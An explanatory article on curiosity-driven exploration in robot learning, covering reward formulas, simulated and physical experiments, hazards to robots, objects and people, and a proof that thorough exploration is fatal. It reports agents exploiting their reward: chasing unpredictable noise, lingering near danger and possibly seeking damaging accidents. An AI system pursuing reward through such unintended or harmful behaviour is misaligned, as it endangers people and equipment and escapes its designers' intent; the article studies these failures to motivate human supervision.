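# Curiosity-driven exploration in robots and the need for human supervision

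## How a robot is made curious

A curious robot learns by trying things out and scoring its own experience, giving the highest scores to whatever it failed to predict. Engineers build such robots because ordinary robot training requires somebody to define success for every task. That is manageable for one or two tasks, but a robot that keeps learning for years might need thousands. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) added, in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, that people are often wrong about which tasks will be easy for a machine. Curiosity lets the robot practise before anyone has chosen a task. It also leads the robot into situations whose dangers nobody has checked, so a person has to watch it and be able to stop it, which is a different job from supervising a learner by labelling its data.

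### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward, a numerical score, as possible. At each step, the robot reads its sensors, and the readings (joint angles, camera image, whether a button is down) together make up the state. A rule called the policy, usually a neural network, picks an action based on the state, such as turning the shoulder by 8 degrees. The arm moves, the robot receives a reward for that step, and the sensors give a new state, from which the policy picks the next action. Over many steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it picks better-scoring actions more often. Later rewards also count, discounted for each step of delay, so the policy can learn to take some low-scoring steps to reach a high-scoring one.

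A person normally writes the reward, such as one point whenever a red cube is off the table. But an arm with an untrained policy moves at random and may never lift the cube, so its score stays at zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The arm has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know in order to learn from them. Random movement is the crudest form of exploration, and curiosity is an attempt to improve on it.

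A curiosity reward, which the literature also calls an intrinsic reward, is a score the robot computes for itself for meeting something new or badly predicted. To compute it, the robot needs a world model: a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Where there is also a task, the robot adds the two rewards together. In the notation of *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, the total is

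$$r = r^{e} + \eta\, r^{i}$$

where $r^{e}$ is the task reward, $r^{i}$ the curiosity reward, and $\eta$ a weight that the designer can shrink as training goes on. Shrinking it matters. Curiosity that persists can keep the robot fiddling with things it already understands, and it can pull the finished policy away from the best solution to the task.

With no task, $r^{e}$ drops out and curiosity is the only reward, so nothing counts as finished. The reward also changes during training, because an event stops being surprising once the world model has learned it, whereas the reward for lifting a cube stays the same.

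### Three formulas for curiosity

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first versions around 1990. His earliest one rewarded a controller in proportion to the prediction error of its world model. Write $s$ for the state, $a$ for the action, $s'$ for the state that follows and $f$ for the world model, and a common modern form is

$$r = \lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2$$

or, in words, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened.

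Much later work changes what goes into that comparison. Deepak Pathak and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which compares forecast and outcome in a compressed description of the scene rather than in raw sensor readings. To get the description, a network learns to guess which action the agent took between two successive moments, so the description keeps what helps with that guess and can drop the rest. A more recent variant, for automated vehicles exploring unknown spaces, comes from *DREAMer-VXS* (2025). Its world model estimates the situation twice, once before the new sensor reading and once after, and the reward is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

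$$r^{i} = \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\text{estimate after} \,\Vert\, \text{estimate before}\big)$$

The vehicle receives a large reward for a reading that changes the world model's estimate a lot. Calculating this reward requires no extra network, since the world model already computes the estimates before and after the reading.

A second approach trains several world models and rewards the robot for going where they differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, borrowed it from active learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which examples are most worth labelling. They trained five models, each from a different random starting point and on a different random sample of the same experience. The reward is the variance of the forecasts around their average $\bar f$:

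$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2$$

All $k$ models have had enough data to make the same prediction in places the robot knows well, but their predictions differ in unfamiliar places. The formula doesn't use the outcome $s'$, so the robot can compute this reward before it moves.

The remaining formula rewards learning progress, the fall in error over time:

$$r = \bar e(t-\tau) - \bar e(t)$$

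Here $\bar e$ is an average over recent squared errors and $\tau$ is the gap between the two averages. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described an early version, in which the controller sought situations where it predicted that its world model would become more reliable. Oudeyer and colleagues made the idea work on a physical robot, with $\tau$ typically set to 15 predictions. When a robot switches from a hard activity to an easy one, its error drops, and a naive formula would reward the switch even though the robot has learned nothing. To avoid this, their system splits experience into regions of similar situations, keeps a separate error record for each, and measures progress only within a region.

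Researchers put a robot on a baby's play mat with objects to manipulate. It began with situations that were easy to learn and moved on to harder ones, avoiding those with nothing to learn. The mat also held a second robot, programmed to imitate the first robot's sounds, according to *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) classified the wider family of curiosity rewards and traced them back to psychology.

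### A block that slides too far

Suppose a robot pushes a block that its world model predicts will slide 2 cm, and the block slides 10 cm. The error is 8 cm, so the prediction-error reward is 8² = 64. Assume for simplicity that the error halves each time the robot repeats the push. For the disagreement reward, assume five models that first predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm and learn at the same rate.

| Push | Average forecast (cm) | Actual slide (cm) | Prediction-error reward | Disagreement reward | Fall in squared error since last push |
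|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 64 | 2 | none yet |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0.13 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

All three rewards shrink, and the robot looks for something else to do. The first row shows a weakness of the disagreement reward. The five models' forecasts were badly wrong but similar to one another, so the reward was only 2. If all five had forecast exactly 2 cm, it would have been zero.

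Now give the robot a block with a loose weight inside. It slides either 2 cm or 10 cm, with equal probability, and nothing the robot can sense tells it which. The best available forecast is the average, 6 cm, and that forecast is off by 4 cm every single time. The prediction-error reward is therefore 16 on the first well-informed push and still 16 on the ten-thousandth. By then the ordinary block earns nothing, so a policy trained on prediction error will go on pushing the rattling one indefinitely. Learning progress gives 16 − 16 = 0. Disagreement also gives zero, because all five models end up forecasting 6 cm. (Real noise is less tidy than this, and the errors jump about from push to push, which is why the learning-progress formula compares averages instead of single errors.)

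This is the noise problem, and it arises with much more than loaded blocks. Oudeyer and colleagues described a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the collisions stay interesting to the robot and are sometimes dangerous. Pathak and colleagues gave the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' motion isn't random either, but it is far too complicated to predict.

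Pathak and colleagues also compared disagreement with prediction error using images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Even after training had converged, prediction error gave the 1s a higher reward, while disagreement had fallen to almost nothing for both. Disagreement also did better in a simulated maze with a television whose channels the agent could change, but the two performed alike once the television was removed. The compressed descriptions of 2017 do not fix prediction error's problem with the television, because the agent's own button press causes the noise.

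Learning progress is also slow to measure, because estimating a trend takes many samples, and in a small world the robot may have mastered a region before the trend becomes visible. Hester and Stone (2015), in *Intrinsically motivated model learning for developing curious robots*, had this problem when they tried a progress-based reward in a simulated set of locked rooms. They concluded that the best curiosity reward depends on the learning algorithm and the surroundings. That seems right, and it means that nobody can choose a reward from the formulas alone.

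### A simulated arm and a simulated humanoid

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a system called SelMo to test what a robot does when curiosity is its only reward for a very long time (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021, *Is Curiosity All You Need?*). In one experiment, a simulated JACO arm with a three-fingered gripper had two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. In another, a simulated OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints, was on a flat plane. Each robot trained for 100,000 episodes. An episode was one attempt from a fresh start and lasted 20 seconds for the arm and up to 10 for the humanoid.

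The reward was prediction error, squashed so that it could never exceed 1:

$$r = \tanh\!\big(10 \times \text{squared error}\big)$$

SelMo scales all sensor values to between −1 and 1. If the block from the example sat on a table one metre wide, the 8 cm miss would be 0.16 on that scale, and the reward would be about 0.25. After one repetition, with a miss of 4 cm, the reward would be about 0.06.

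The arm soon found the cubes and pushed them around. It learned to shove a cube up a sloping wall to make it easier to grab, and by about 15,000 episodes it preferred the red cube and was lifting it for sustained periods. By 25,000 it could pick up an object without using the slope. After about 40,000 it began carrying objects out of the workspace. Around 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it started moving both cubes at once.

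The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. The simulator ended an episode whenever the robot's hip tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, so staying upright gave it more time to collect reward, even though balance was not an explicit goal. It then learned to take stumbling steps, to take bigger steps with swinging arms (around episode 30,000), and to stand on one foot (nearly 40,000). It learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led to sitting down. By episode 55,000 it had gone back to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps.

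None of these behaviours lasted. Once the arm had lifted the red cube often enough, the world model predicted the lift well, the reward for it shrank, and training shifted the policy toward behaviour that earned more. The new behaviour overwrote the old one in the same network. Groth and colleagues saw this mainly as waste, so they saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes to keep the useful behaviours. With the help of copies saved between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes, a new policy learned to lift the red cube about as fast as it did with a series of practice rewards designed by hand.

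The drift is the more important finding for anyone supervising such a robot. Someone who watched the arm for 30,000 episodes would have seen it stay with the cubes in the bin, and would have had little reason to expect it to start carrying them elsewhere. Each published timeline describes a single simulated run, so the exact episode counts may not hold for other runs. But the drift follows from the formula, and any reward that fades with familiarity should produce it.

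### From the simulator to the workshop

Hester and Stone had tested a curiosity algorithm on a physical robot several years earlier. The algorithm, TEXPLORE-VANIR (spelled TEXPLORE-VENIR in some press coverage, including ZME Science's), ran on a Nao, a small humanoid made by Aldebaran. The Nao sat on the floor with a cymbal within reach, a square of pink tape on its hand and a button on its right foot. Three times a second, it could turn one of two shoulder joints by 8 degrees in either direction or do nothing.

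The world model was a random forest, a set of decision trees, each trained on a different part of the data. The robot received one reward for disagreement between the trees. It received a second for novelty, which grew with the distance between the current state and the nearest state in which the robot had already tried the same action. The novelty reward covers the case where the trees agree but are all wrong. Hester and Stone also count it as an advantage that, given enough time, this reward drives the robot to try every action in every state, though this is alarming in a robot that can break things.

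After 400 steps of exploration, a little over two minutes, the curious Nao had pressed its foot button in 7 of 13 trials, while a Nao moving at random never pressed it. The curious robot also brought nearly twice as much pink into view as the random one did. The cymbal was harder. When Hester and Stone later set noise-making as a task, the robot learned to hit the cymbal in one trial out of five. These small numbers, from a robot with two working joints, support the modest claim that curiosity finds things random motion misses.

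Pathak and colleagues used disagreement among prediction models as the reward for a Sawyer, a seven-jointed arm that pushed and grasped objects on a table. After 700 interactions, the arm made contact with objects it had never seen in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random motion and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The last comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of disagreement, because the two policies also learned by different methods.

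Experiments on physical robots from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports that robots without curiosity needed twice the training to reach 80.8% success, but this result concerns learning speed and has little bearing on what happens to a machine in a workshop. In October 2026, *Learning to See through Action* compared five exploration strategies on two models of robot arm, one of which sometimes had a human-like hand. Adding world-model error to a purely visual curiosity reward made learning faster and more accurate. All the arms were simulated in the physics program MuJoCo, with ten copies running in parallel.

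Simulators are attractive because they reset the scene automatically after every episode, whereas on hardware somebody has to do it. People put out new objects by hand whenever the Sawyer had completed 100 interactions or cleared its table. SelMo's humanoid began all of its 100,000 episodes standing upright, and a physical one would need a person or machine to stand it up again after each fall. The arm's 100,000 episodes come to 23 days of continuous motion, not counting time spent putting the cubes back.

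Motion on that scale also wears out gears, cables and grippers, and the robot may hit itself. The Nao could get a task reward for the noise of knocking its arm against its own body, though it got a larger one for hitting a cymbal.

Some accidents leave a robot in a trap, a state from which it cannot return to normal operation, such as being broken. Curiosity gives a robot some reason to avoid traps, because a broken robot meets nothing new, and SelMo's humanoid learned to stay upright for a similar reason. But it learned by repeatedly starting to fall in a world where falling did no damage. Real robots need safe exploration, which means staying within safety limits during learning as well as after it. None of the three formulas contains a term for damage or for people, so a person who reaches across the table to replace a cube counts only as one more thing that the world model predicts badly.

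## Working out where curiosity leads to harm

Someone has to work out where a robot's curiosity will lead to harm, and they can do much of this before the robot moves. Suppose the robot is an arm with a two-fingered gripper, bolted to a table. It has joint-angle sensors, a camera and force sensors in its fingertips. Some wooden blocks and a drinking glass are on the table, and a technician puts back anything that falls off.

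The hazard list starts with everything the arm can touch, including the blocks, the glass, the table, the arm's own cables and the technician's hands. If the gripper could throw something, the list also includes whatever that object could hit. For each item, the person in charge estimates how badly the world model will predict it and whether practice will improve the predictions, because these largely determine how much time the robot will spend on it. They then identify the worst outcome, who or what it would harm, and which sensor reading would change if it happened. Items that could produce both high reward and serious harm go at the top if no sensor would detect the harm.

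The list also goes out of date. SelMo's arm began carrying objects out of its workspace only after long training, so a glass that seems safe in the first week may be at risk by the fifth.

### Why curiosity leads to rough handling

Exploration causes collisions even when the robot gets no reward for them. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) had a simulated arm with no curiosity reward learn to reach a target near an obstacle by randomly varying its movements. The arm hit something in 4 of 10 training trials, each of up to 300 attempts, and in none once they had built obstacle avoidance into the controller. Curiosity can encourage collisions, because a hard contact is difficult to predict and therefore earns a reward.

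*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gripper one centimetre above a block and a gripper pressing on it are in nearly the same position, but what happens next is completely different. When two hard surfaces meet, the force jumps from zero in a fraction of a second, so a tiny error in the predicted position becomes a large error in the predicted force. *ContactExplorer* (2026), a paper on exploration with multi-fingered hands, describes force signals as too noisy and unstable to be a good measure of novelty. Its method instead rewards the robot for new pairings of finger and object region.

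There is also older evidence from a physical robot. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) had a curious learner control an iCub, a child-sized humanoid with cable-driven shoulders. The learner's reward was the change in its world model's estimated probabilities after each movement. In one experiment the arm had 81 postures and 1,296 possible moves between neighbouring ones. The reward for a move that ended where expected fell from 0.059 to 0.005 within three repetitions, while a move whose outcome kept changing still earned 0.028.

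In 4,000 moves, the iCub repeated a few far more often than the rest, and these ran its shoulder into the limits of its cables. Frank and colleagues warn that a controller that doesn't avoid such positions will break the cables. A separate low-level program protected them by pushing the joints back from their limits, whatever the learner commanded. When the researchers placed the robot at a work table for just over two days, it began touching the table often.

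Contact isn't always what curiosity finds, however. Iten and colleagues argue that a robot can collect reward just as well by waving its gripper through unexplored air. They trained a simulated gripper on disagreement between world models, as Pathak and colleagues had done, but split the reward by sense:

$$r = \omega_{v}\,\sigma_{v} + \omega_{t}\,\sigma_{t} + \omega_{z}\,\sigma_{z}$$

Here $\sigma_v$, $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_z$ are the disagreements about the camera image, about touch and about a combined internal description of the situation, and the designer chooses the weights $\omega$. The gripper rarely engaged with the object when touch had no weight, but it learned to grasp without any task reward when touch was weighted. In a scene with four objects, it grasped mostly one of them when only touch was weighted, and about two when vision was added.

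The hazard list therefore depends on which sensors feed the reward. An arm whose curiosity reward comes from its fingertip sensors will seek contact, while one whose reward comes only from its camera image may hover for weeks. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that contact-seeking curiosity does not itself keep forces safe or prevent unintended contact with other objects. They did not test fragile objects or a physical robot.

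The reward formulas score damage like any other outcome. If a gripper finger snaps off and ends up 8 cm from its predicted position, the robot receives a reward of 64, the same as for the block that slid 8 cm too far.

Exploration can also cause less dramatic harm by wearing a robot down. Many learning algorithms explore by adding a fresh random number to every action, so they may command a joint to speed up and then, a twentieth of a second later, to slow down. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that this often works very well in simulation but makes real robots shake, which leads to poor exploration or even damage. They tied the random disturbance to the robot's state and redrew it only at intervals, then trained a tendon-driven robot, a four-legged robot and a radio-controlled car directly on the hardware. *Fade to... Red?*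 (2026) reports that "red" noise, in which each random value resembles the one before, gave smoother motion and considerably faster learning than Raffin and colleagues' method.

*Fade to... Red?* measures smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It separates the jerk of the finished policy from the jerk of exploration, which dominates during training. Someone estimating wear on a curious robot should look at exploration, since a robot with no task to finish may keep exploring for as long as it has power.

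Repeated small collisions also damage robots. *ROBEL* (2019), which describes low-cost robots for learning experiments, attributes some reliability problems to vibration from repeated impacts and mentions occasional motor failures. *The Open Ant* (2026), by Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, describes a four-legged robot built to withstand the wear of exploration and to be easy to repair. It learned to walk in about an hour with ordinary reinforcement learning. The standard version costs about $2,200 in parts, and a $500 version has plastic gears, which wear and overheat more easily.

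Breaking an object gives a curious robot something new to look at. The nearest evidence comes from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and every brick it hits disappears. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play with prediction error as its only reward, and its score went up anyway. They attribute this to the pattern of remaining bricks, which becomes more complicated as bricks disappear and so keeps producing prediction errors. A glass that falls off the table and breaks would likewise produce prediction errors in the arm's camera view. The reward for smashing glasses would fade, but only after the robot had broken enough of them.

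The technician is probably the least predictable thing in the room. A person's next action depends on intentions that no sensor can detect. A person also reacts to the robot, by flinching or reaching out to stop it, so the robot can cause the unpredictable event itself, much as an agent does by changing the channel on a television. Disagreement between models would protect less here than it does against random noise, because people change their habits and the models might keep disagreeing for a long time.

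The risk to people is an inference, because none of these experiments put a person within reach of a curious robot. The closest case is the iCub's table. Separate learners controlled the robot's two arms and its torso, and the arms had no information about the torso's posture. When the torso leaned forward, the table was suddenly in the way. Frank and colleagues observe that, for an arm's learner, this is the same as a table that moves by itself. The moves affected by the table kept their reward the longest, and the robot chose them much more often than others. A hand reaching in to replace a block is also an obstacle that comes and goes for reasons the arm cannot sense.

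The hazard lies in the learning period, and the knowledge the robot gains then is useful later. Frank and colleagues point out that if one removes the curiosity reward and gives the iCub a target posture, its learned model will produce plans that avoid the unpredictable regions.

### What the robot can feel

A robot can learn to avoid only what its sensors detect. Here is part of the list for the example arm, which separates harm to the robot, to objects and to people.

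| Event | Who or what it harms | What the sensors register | Does the run end by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertip strikes the table | Robot | A spike in force | No |
| Forearm strikes the table | Robot | A joint stops short of its target | No |
| A gear wears down | Robot | Nothing at first, later small position errors | Only when the gear fails |
| The glass breaks | Object | A changed camera image, perhaps a small force | No |
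| A block flies off the table | Object, possibly a person | The block leaves the image | No |
| The gripper pinches the technician's finger | Person | A force like that of gripping any soft object | No |
| The forearm strikes the technician's head | Person | A joint stops short of its target | No |

The robot's inputs cover harm to its own body best, but even that coverage has gaps. The Open Ant's policy receives 24 numbers describing its joint angles and speeds, the motion of its torso, and the direction of its goal. Motor load and temperature are available but are not among these standard inputs, so the policy receives no direct sign that a motor is about to burn out. Lupu and colleagues say that overheating is also hard to reproduce in a simulator.

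A robot's sensors are worst at detecting harm to people. A fingertip sensor gives the same reading for 5 N on a block and 5 N on an eyelid. More sensors would help the robot detect that it has touched something, but only a person is likely to know whether the touch hurt, because that depends on where it landed and on whom.

### A hand that learned to press gently

If the problem is a missing term for damage, one remedy is to add one. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues did this in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that is prone to wear because its 20 motors pull on tendons. They worked mainly in simulation, then repeated part of the work on a real hand.

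They considered simply limiting the motors' strength. But hammering a nail or turning a lever takes a moment of high force, and a limit that allows this also allows the same force at every other moment. So they penalised impact, which they defined as the increase in force $F$ from one time step to the next:

$$m = \max(0,\; F_{t+1} - F_t)$$

By this measure, a hand can push with 20 N and cause almost no impact, provided it builds up the force slowly. Some impact is unavoidable, since every touch starts from zero. A function $A$, running from 1 down to 0, therefore sets how acceptable an impact is, and the penalty $r^{f}$ adds up the unacceptable part over the fingertips:

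$$A(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(m-2)}} \qquad\qquad r^{f} = -\sum_{i} \big(1 - A(m_i)\big)\, m_i$$

For a single fingertip, that works out as follows.

| Increase in force in one step (N) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 10.00 |

Ideally, $A$ would reflect the real probability of damage. Huang and colleagues had too little damage data to estimate that probability, so they chose the curve themselves.

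They describe the penalty as a pain signal, and it had the side effect one might expect from pain. To counteract it, they tried adding curiosity in two different forms. General surprise rewarded the hand when its next joint positions, speeds and touch readings differed from the forecasts of its world model. Surprise about the penalty was narrower. Five networks learned to predict how large a penalty each action would bring, and the hand received a reward when the actual penalty was one they had considered improbable:

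$$r^{s} = B(r^{f})\,\big[-\log p(r^{f}) - r^{f}\big] \quad \text{if } r^{f} < 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $p(r^{f})$ is the probability density that the five networks together gave to the penalty that occurred, and $B$ is another acceptability curve, near 1 for small penalties and near 0 for large ones. The formula is easier to read with the penalty added back in:

$$r^{f} + r^{s} = B\,\big[-\log p(r^{f})\big] + (1-B)\,r^{f}$$

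For a light touch, $B$ is near 1, so the hand is rewarded for surprise with almost no penalty. As blows get heavier, $B$ falls towards 0, which removes the reward for surprise and leaves the penalty. Without $B$, the hand could have earned reward from harder and harder blows as long as their results stayed difficult to predict. Shifting the curve so that $B$ stays high at larger penalties makes tasks easier to learn but raises the average impact, so the designer has to choose how much impact to accept.

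Huang and colleagues first let the simulated hand explore a block with no task. With general surprise alone, the peak impact in each run was mostly between 5 and 15 N. Adding the penalty reduced this to between 0 and 5 N for both forms of curiosity. These counts exclude runs with no impact, which matters because the hand with general surprise plus the penalty mostly tried out interesting finger positions and touched little, while the hand with curiosity about the penalty kept touching gently.

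In the next experiment, a run ended with a reward of 1 as soon as any fingertip pressed the block with more than 5 N. With only this task reward, the hand learned quickly but hit the block hard. With the penalty added and no curiosity, it never learned to press the block, because it encountered the penalty for touching long before the reward for pressing and learned to avoid all contact. Curiosity based on general surprise did not solve this problem, and neither did the 2017 curiosity method that compares compressed descriptions. With curiosity based on surprise about the penalty, the hand learned about as fast as it had without any penalty, with much lower impacts.

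The last task used a fragile block. An impact above 3 N counted as breaking it, which ended the run with a penalty of 0.5, while pressing with more than 5 N now earned a reward of 5. The hand could press that hard without breaking the block, because at 20 control steps a second, two increases of 2.6 N reach 5.2 N in a tenth of a second. This time, the hand trained on task reward alone failed as well. It broke the block a few times by accident and learned to leave it alone. Only the hand trained with surprise about the penalty learned effectively on both the ordinary block and the fragile one.

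On the real hand, each method had 25,000 training steps and three attempts from different random starting points. A foam block with a force sensor served as both the ordinary and the fragile block. The method based on surprise about the penalty again succeeded at both tasks. With general surprise, the hand kept exploring its own complicated mechanics, so it struggled even with simple pressing. With random movement or the 2017 method, the hand sometimes hit the block by chance, often with impacts above 5 N.

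These experiments make a good case that a robot can stay curious while treating itself and its surroundings more gently. They also show that punishing harm can backfire, because a robot penalized before it has any success learns to do nothing, which is safe but useless. The fragile block had the same effect without any graded penalty.

The experiments leave out serious hazards. They involved one block, with no camera and no person. Breaking the block ended the run, so curiosity could never lead the hand to explore the pieces. The penalty applies only to sudden force at the fingertips. A fingertip that presses 0.5 N harder at every step reaches 20 N in two seconds with a total penalty of about 0.95, whereas jumping to 20 N in one step incurs a penalty of 20. This is sensible for foam, but a slow squeeze would also hurt a technician's finger trapped against the table. Huang and colleagues suggest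 penalising total force in future work.

Rare disasters are a harder problem because the networks that predict the penalty learn from past impacts. A blow severe enough to wreck the hand would appear in their data at most once, after the damage was done.

Most work from 2026 does not measure how hard a curious robot hits things. *ContactExplorer* argues that Huang and colleagues' gentleness signal is too coarse to teach a hand varied ways of using its fingers. Iten and colleagues report how often their gripper grasped and how many objects it grasped, but not how hard it squeezed, and *Fade to... Red?* measures jerk. The 2019 figures, most of which come from a simulator, remain among the few measurements of how hard such a robot hits things.

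### Would a curious robot look after itself?

There is evidence that curiosity makes a learner careful even without a penalty for dying. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. They removed the signal that marks the end of a game for the learning algorithm, so an agent had reason to avoid dying only if what followed was boring. The agents still learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which the world model already predicted well. In Breakout, dying also restored the familiar full wall of bricks.

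If this carried over to robots, a supervisor could relax a little, because a breakdown should deter a curious arm even more than a trip back to the first level deters a player. The arithmetic supports this only up to a point. Suppose the reward never exceeds 1, as in SelMo, and each step of delay shrinks a future reward by 1%, a common setting. An average reward of $c$ per step, continuing forever, is then worth

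$$\frac{c}{1 - 0.99} = 100\,c$$

Early in training, $c$ might be 0.1, so the future is worth 10 and no single surprise justifies losing it. Later, when the robot has mastered most of its surroundings, $c$ might be 0.005. The future is then worth only 0.5, while a spectacular accident can give a reward of up to 1. A policy that had learned to expect that reward would choose the accident, so the robot may need closer supervision at this stage than earlier in training.

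The game result also depends on repeated attempts, because the agents learned to avoid death by dying and restarting many times. A physical arm that wrecks itself cannot try again, so the learning algorithm cannot adjust the policy. Theorists have written formal proofs about this problem of fatal exploration. Smaller mishaps can teach the arm something, but only about hazards that first occur in a milder form. Light knocks can teach a gripper to expect hard ones, but an arm gets no such warning before it reaches over the edge of a workbench and pulls down a shelf.

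A robot can keep earning curiosity rewards after it is damaged. If a collision loosens the camera cable, the image may flicker at random, and a robot rewarded for prediction error would earn rewards from the flicker, as it would from the unpredictable images on a television. Iten and colleagues say they have not established whether noise, drift and wear in touch sensors can be distinguished from real uncertainty about contact.

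In one of Burda and colleagues' own experiments, the agents' caution did not prevent a breakdown. Curious agents played both sides of Pong, the table-tennis game, and as they got better they kept the ball in play for longer. Eventually, the rallies lasted so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the games console. Its background colours began changing at random and it stopped responding to the agents' actions, which left them trapped.

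Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) weaken the case further in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They tested an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game full of deadly obstacles, combining the game's score with a curiosity reward based on how unfamiliar the current screen was. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They tentatively suggest that it did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience and stay novel. The curiosity reward also spiked when the agent lost a life.

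Together, the two findings mean that an agent that avoids death but seeks out whatever is rare will spend its time right next to danger. In a video game, a skilled agent can jump over the skull again and again. But the iCub sometimes ended up in a different position when sent the same command from the same posture, and a robot with that much play in its joints should not practise near an edge.

Designers have some control over this. In the Montezuma's Revenge study, Burda and colleagues counted curiosity rewards across deaths as one continuous stream, and agents trained on curiosity alone found more rooms that way. They expected that treating a game over as the end of all future reward might make an agent too averse to risk. Counting rewards across deaths made sense for a game, where an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place. For a robot, it is reasonable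 to choose the more cautious version and let damage end the run. But then something has to detect the damage, and most of the events in the table for the example arm do not end a run by themselves. After cracking a glass or bruising a hand, the arm keeps working in slightly less familiar surroundings, so it loses no curiosity reward and has no incentive to avoid doing it again.

Partial damage to the robot may even increase the reward. A bent wrist makes familiar movements end in unexpected places, so the world model's errors rise again, especially for movements that use the wrist. A curious robot would then have a new incentive to use the damaged joint. Even when a robot is only trying to complete a task, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) warns that if it keeps learning while damaged, it may damage itself further by making a wrong decision.

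## Deciding what the robot can avoid on its own

Suppose a curious robot has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each time it tries something. Its chance of surviving $n$ tries is $0.999^n$, so the chance of destruction is about 63% after 1,000 tries and 99% after 5,000. SelMo's simulated arm trained for 100,000 episodes. To keep the total risk at 1% over that many episodes, the risk per episode would have to be about one in ten million.

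A robot's risk of being destroyed should fall as it gains experience, and its long-term survival depends on how quickly that risk falls. If the risk on try number $n$ is 0.1% divided by $n^2$, the total risk over an endless run is about 0.16%. If it is 0.1% divided by $n$, the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An unsupervised robot therefore has to give up dangerous experiments fast enough to survive, while still learning what it needs to know.

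### A proof that thorough exploration is fatal

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can always get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Simulators that reset the scene after every episode, as SelMo's did, come close to meeting this assumption.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly. Their standard of thoroughness is asymptotic optimality. In any environment, the agent's choices must eventually become as good as the best choices available from wherever it has ended up. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Write $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ for the average discounted reward the agent can expect after a history $h_t$ of actions and observations,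 and $V^{*}(h_t)$ for the most that any policy could expect from there. The strong version of the standard is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\big]=0$$

with probability 1. A weaker version only requires the gap to vanish on average over time.

The standard doesn't count anything the agent lost along the way. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing meets it, since no other policy would do better from there. But the standard is still hard to meet, because "any environment" includes every world that a computer program could simulate, even one whose rules change after a million steps.

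The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Without it, an agent could find such a course of action and sensibly stop looking for anything else.

The main step is a lemma called "try everything". If a situation keeps recurring, an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every possible course of action from it, infinitely often. Suppose an arm reaches over the edge of its table five times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that the sixth reach brings maximal reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. But the arm never makes the sixth reach, so it never experiences any difference between the two worlds and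 behaves the same way in both. In the second world it keeps passing up maximal reward for something worse, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The full proof extends this argument to action sequences of any length.

Destruction then follows from the arithmetic at the start of this section. If a sequence of actions has probability at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The agent can escape destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to try the sequence.

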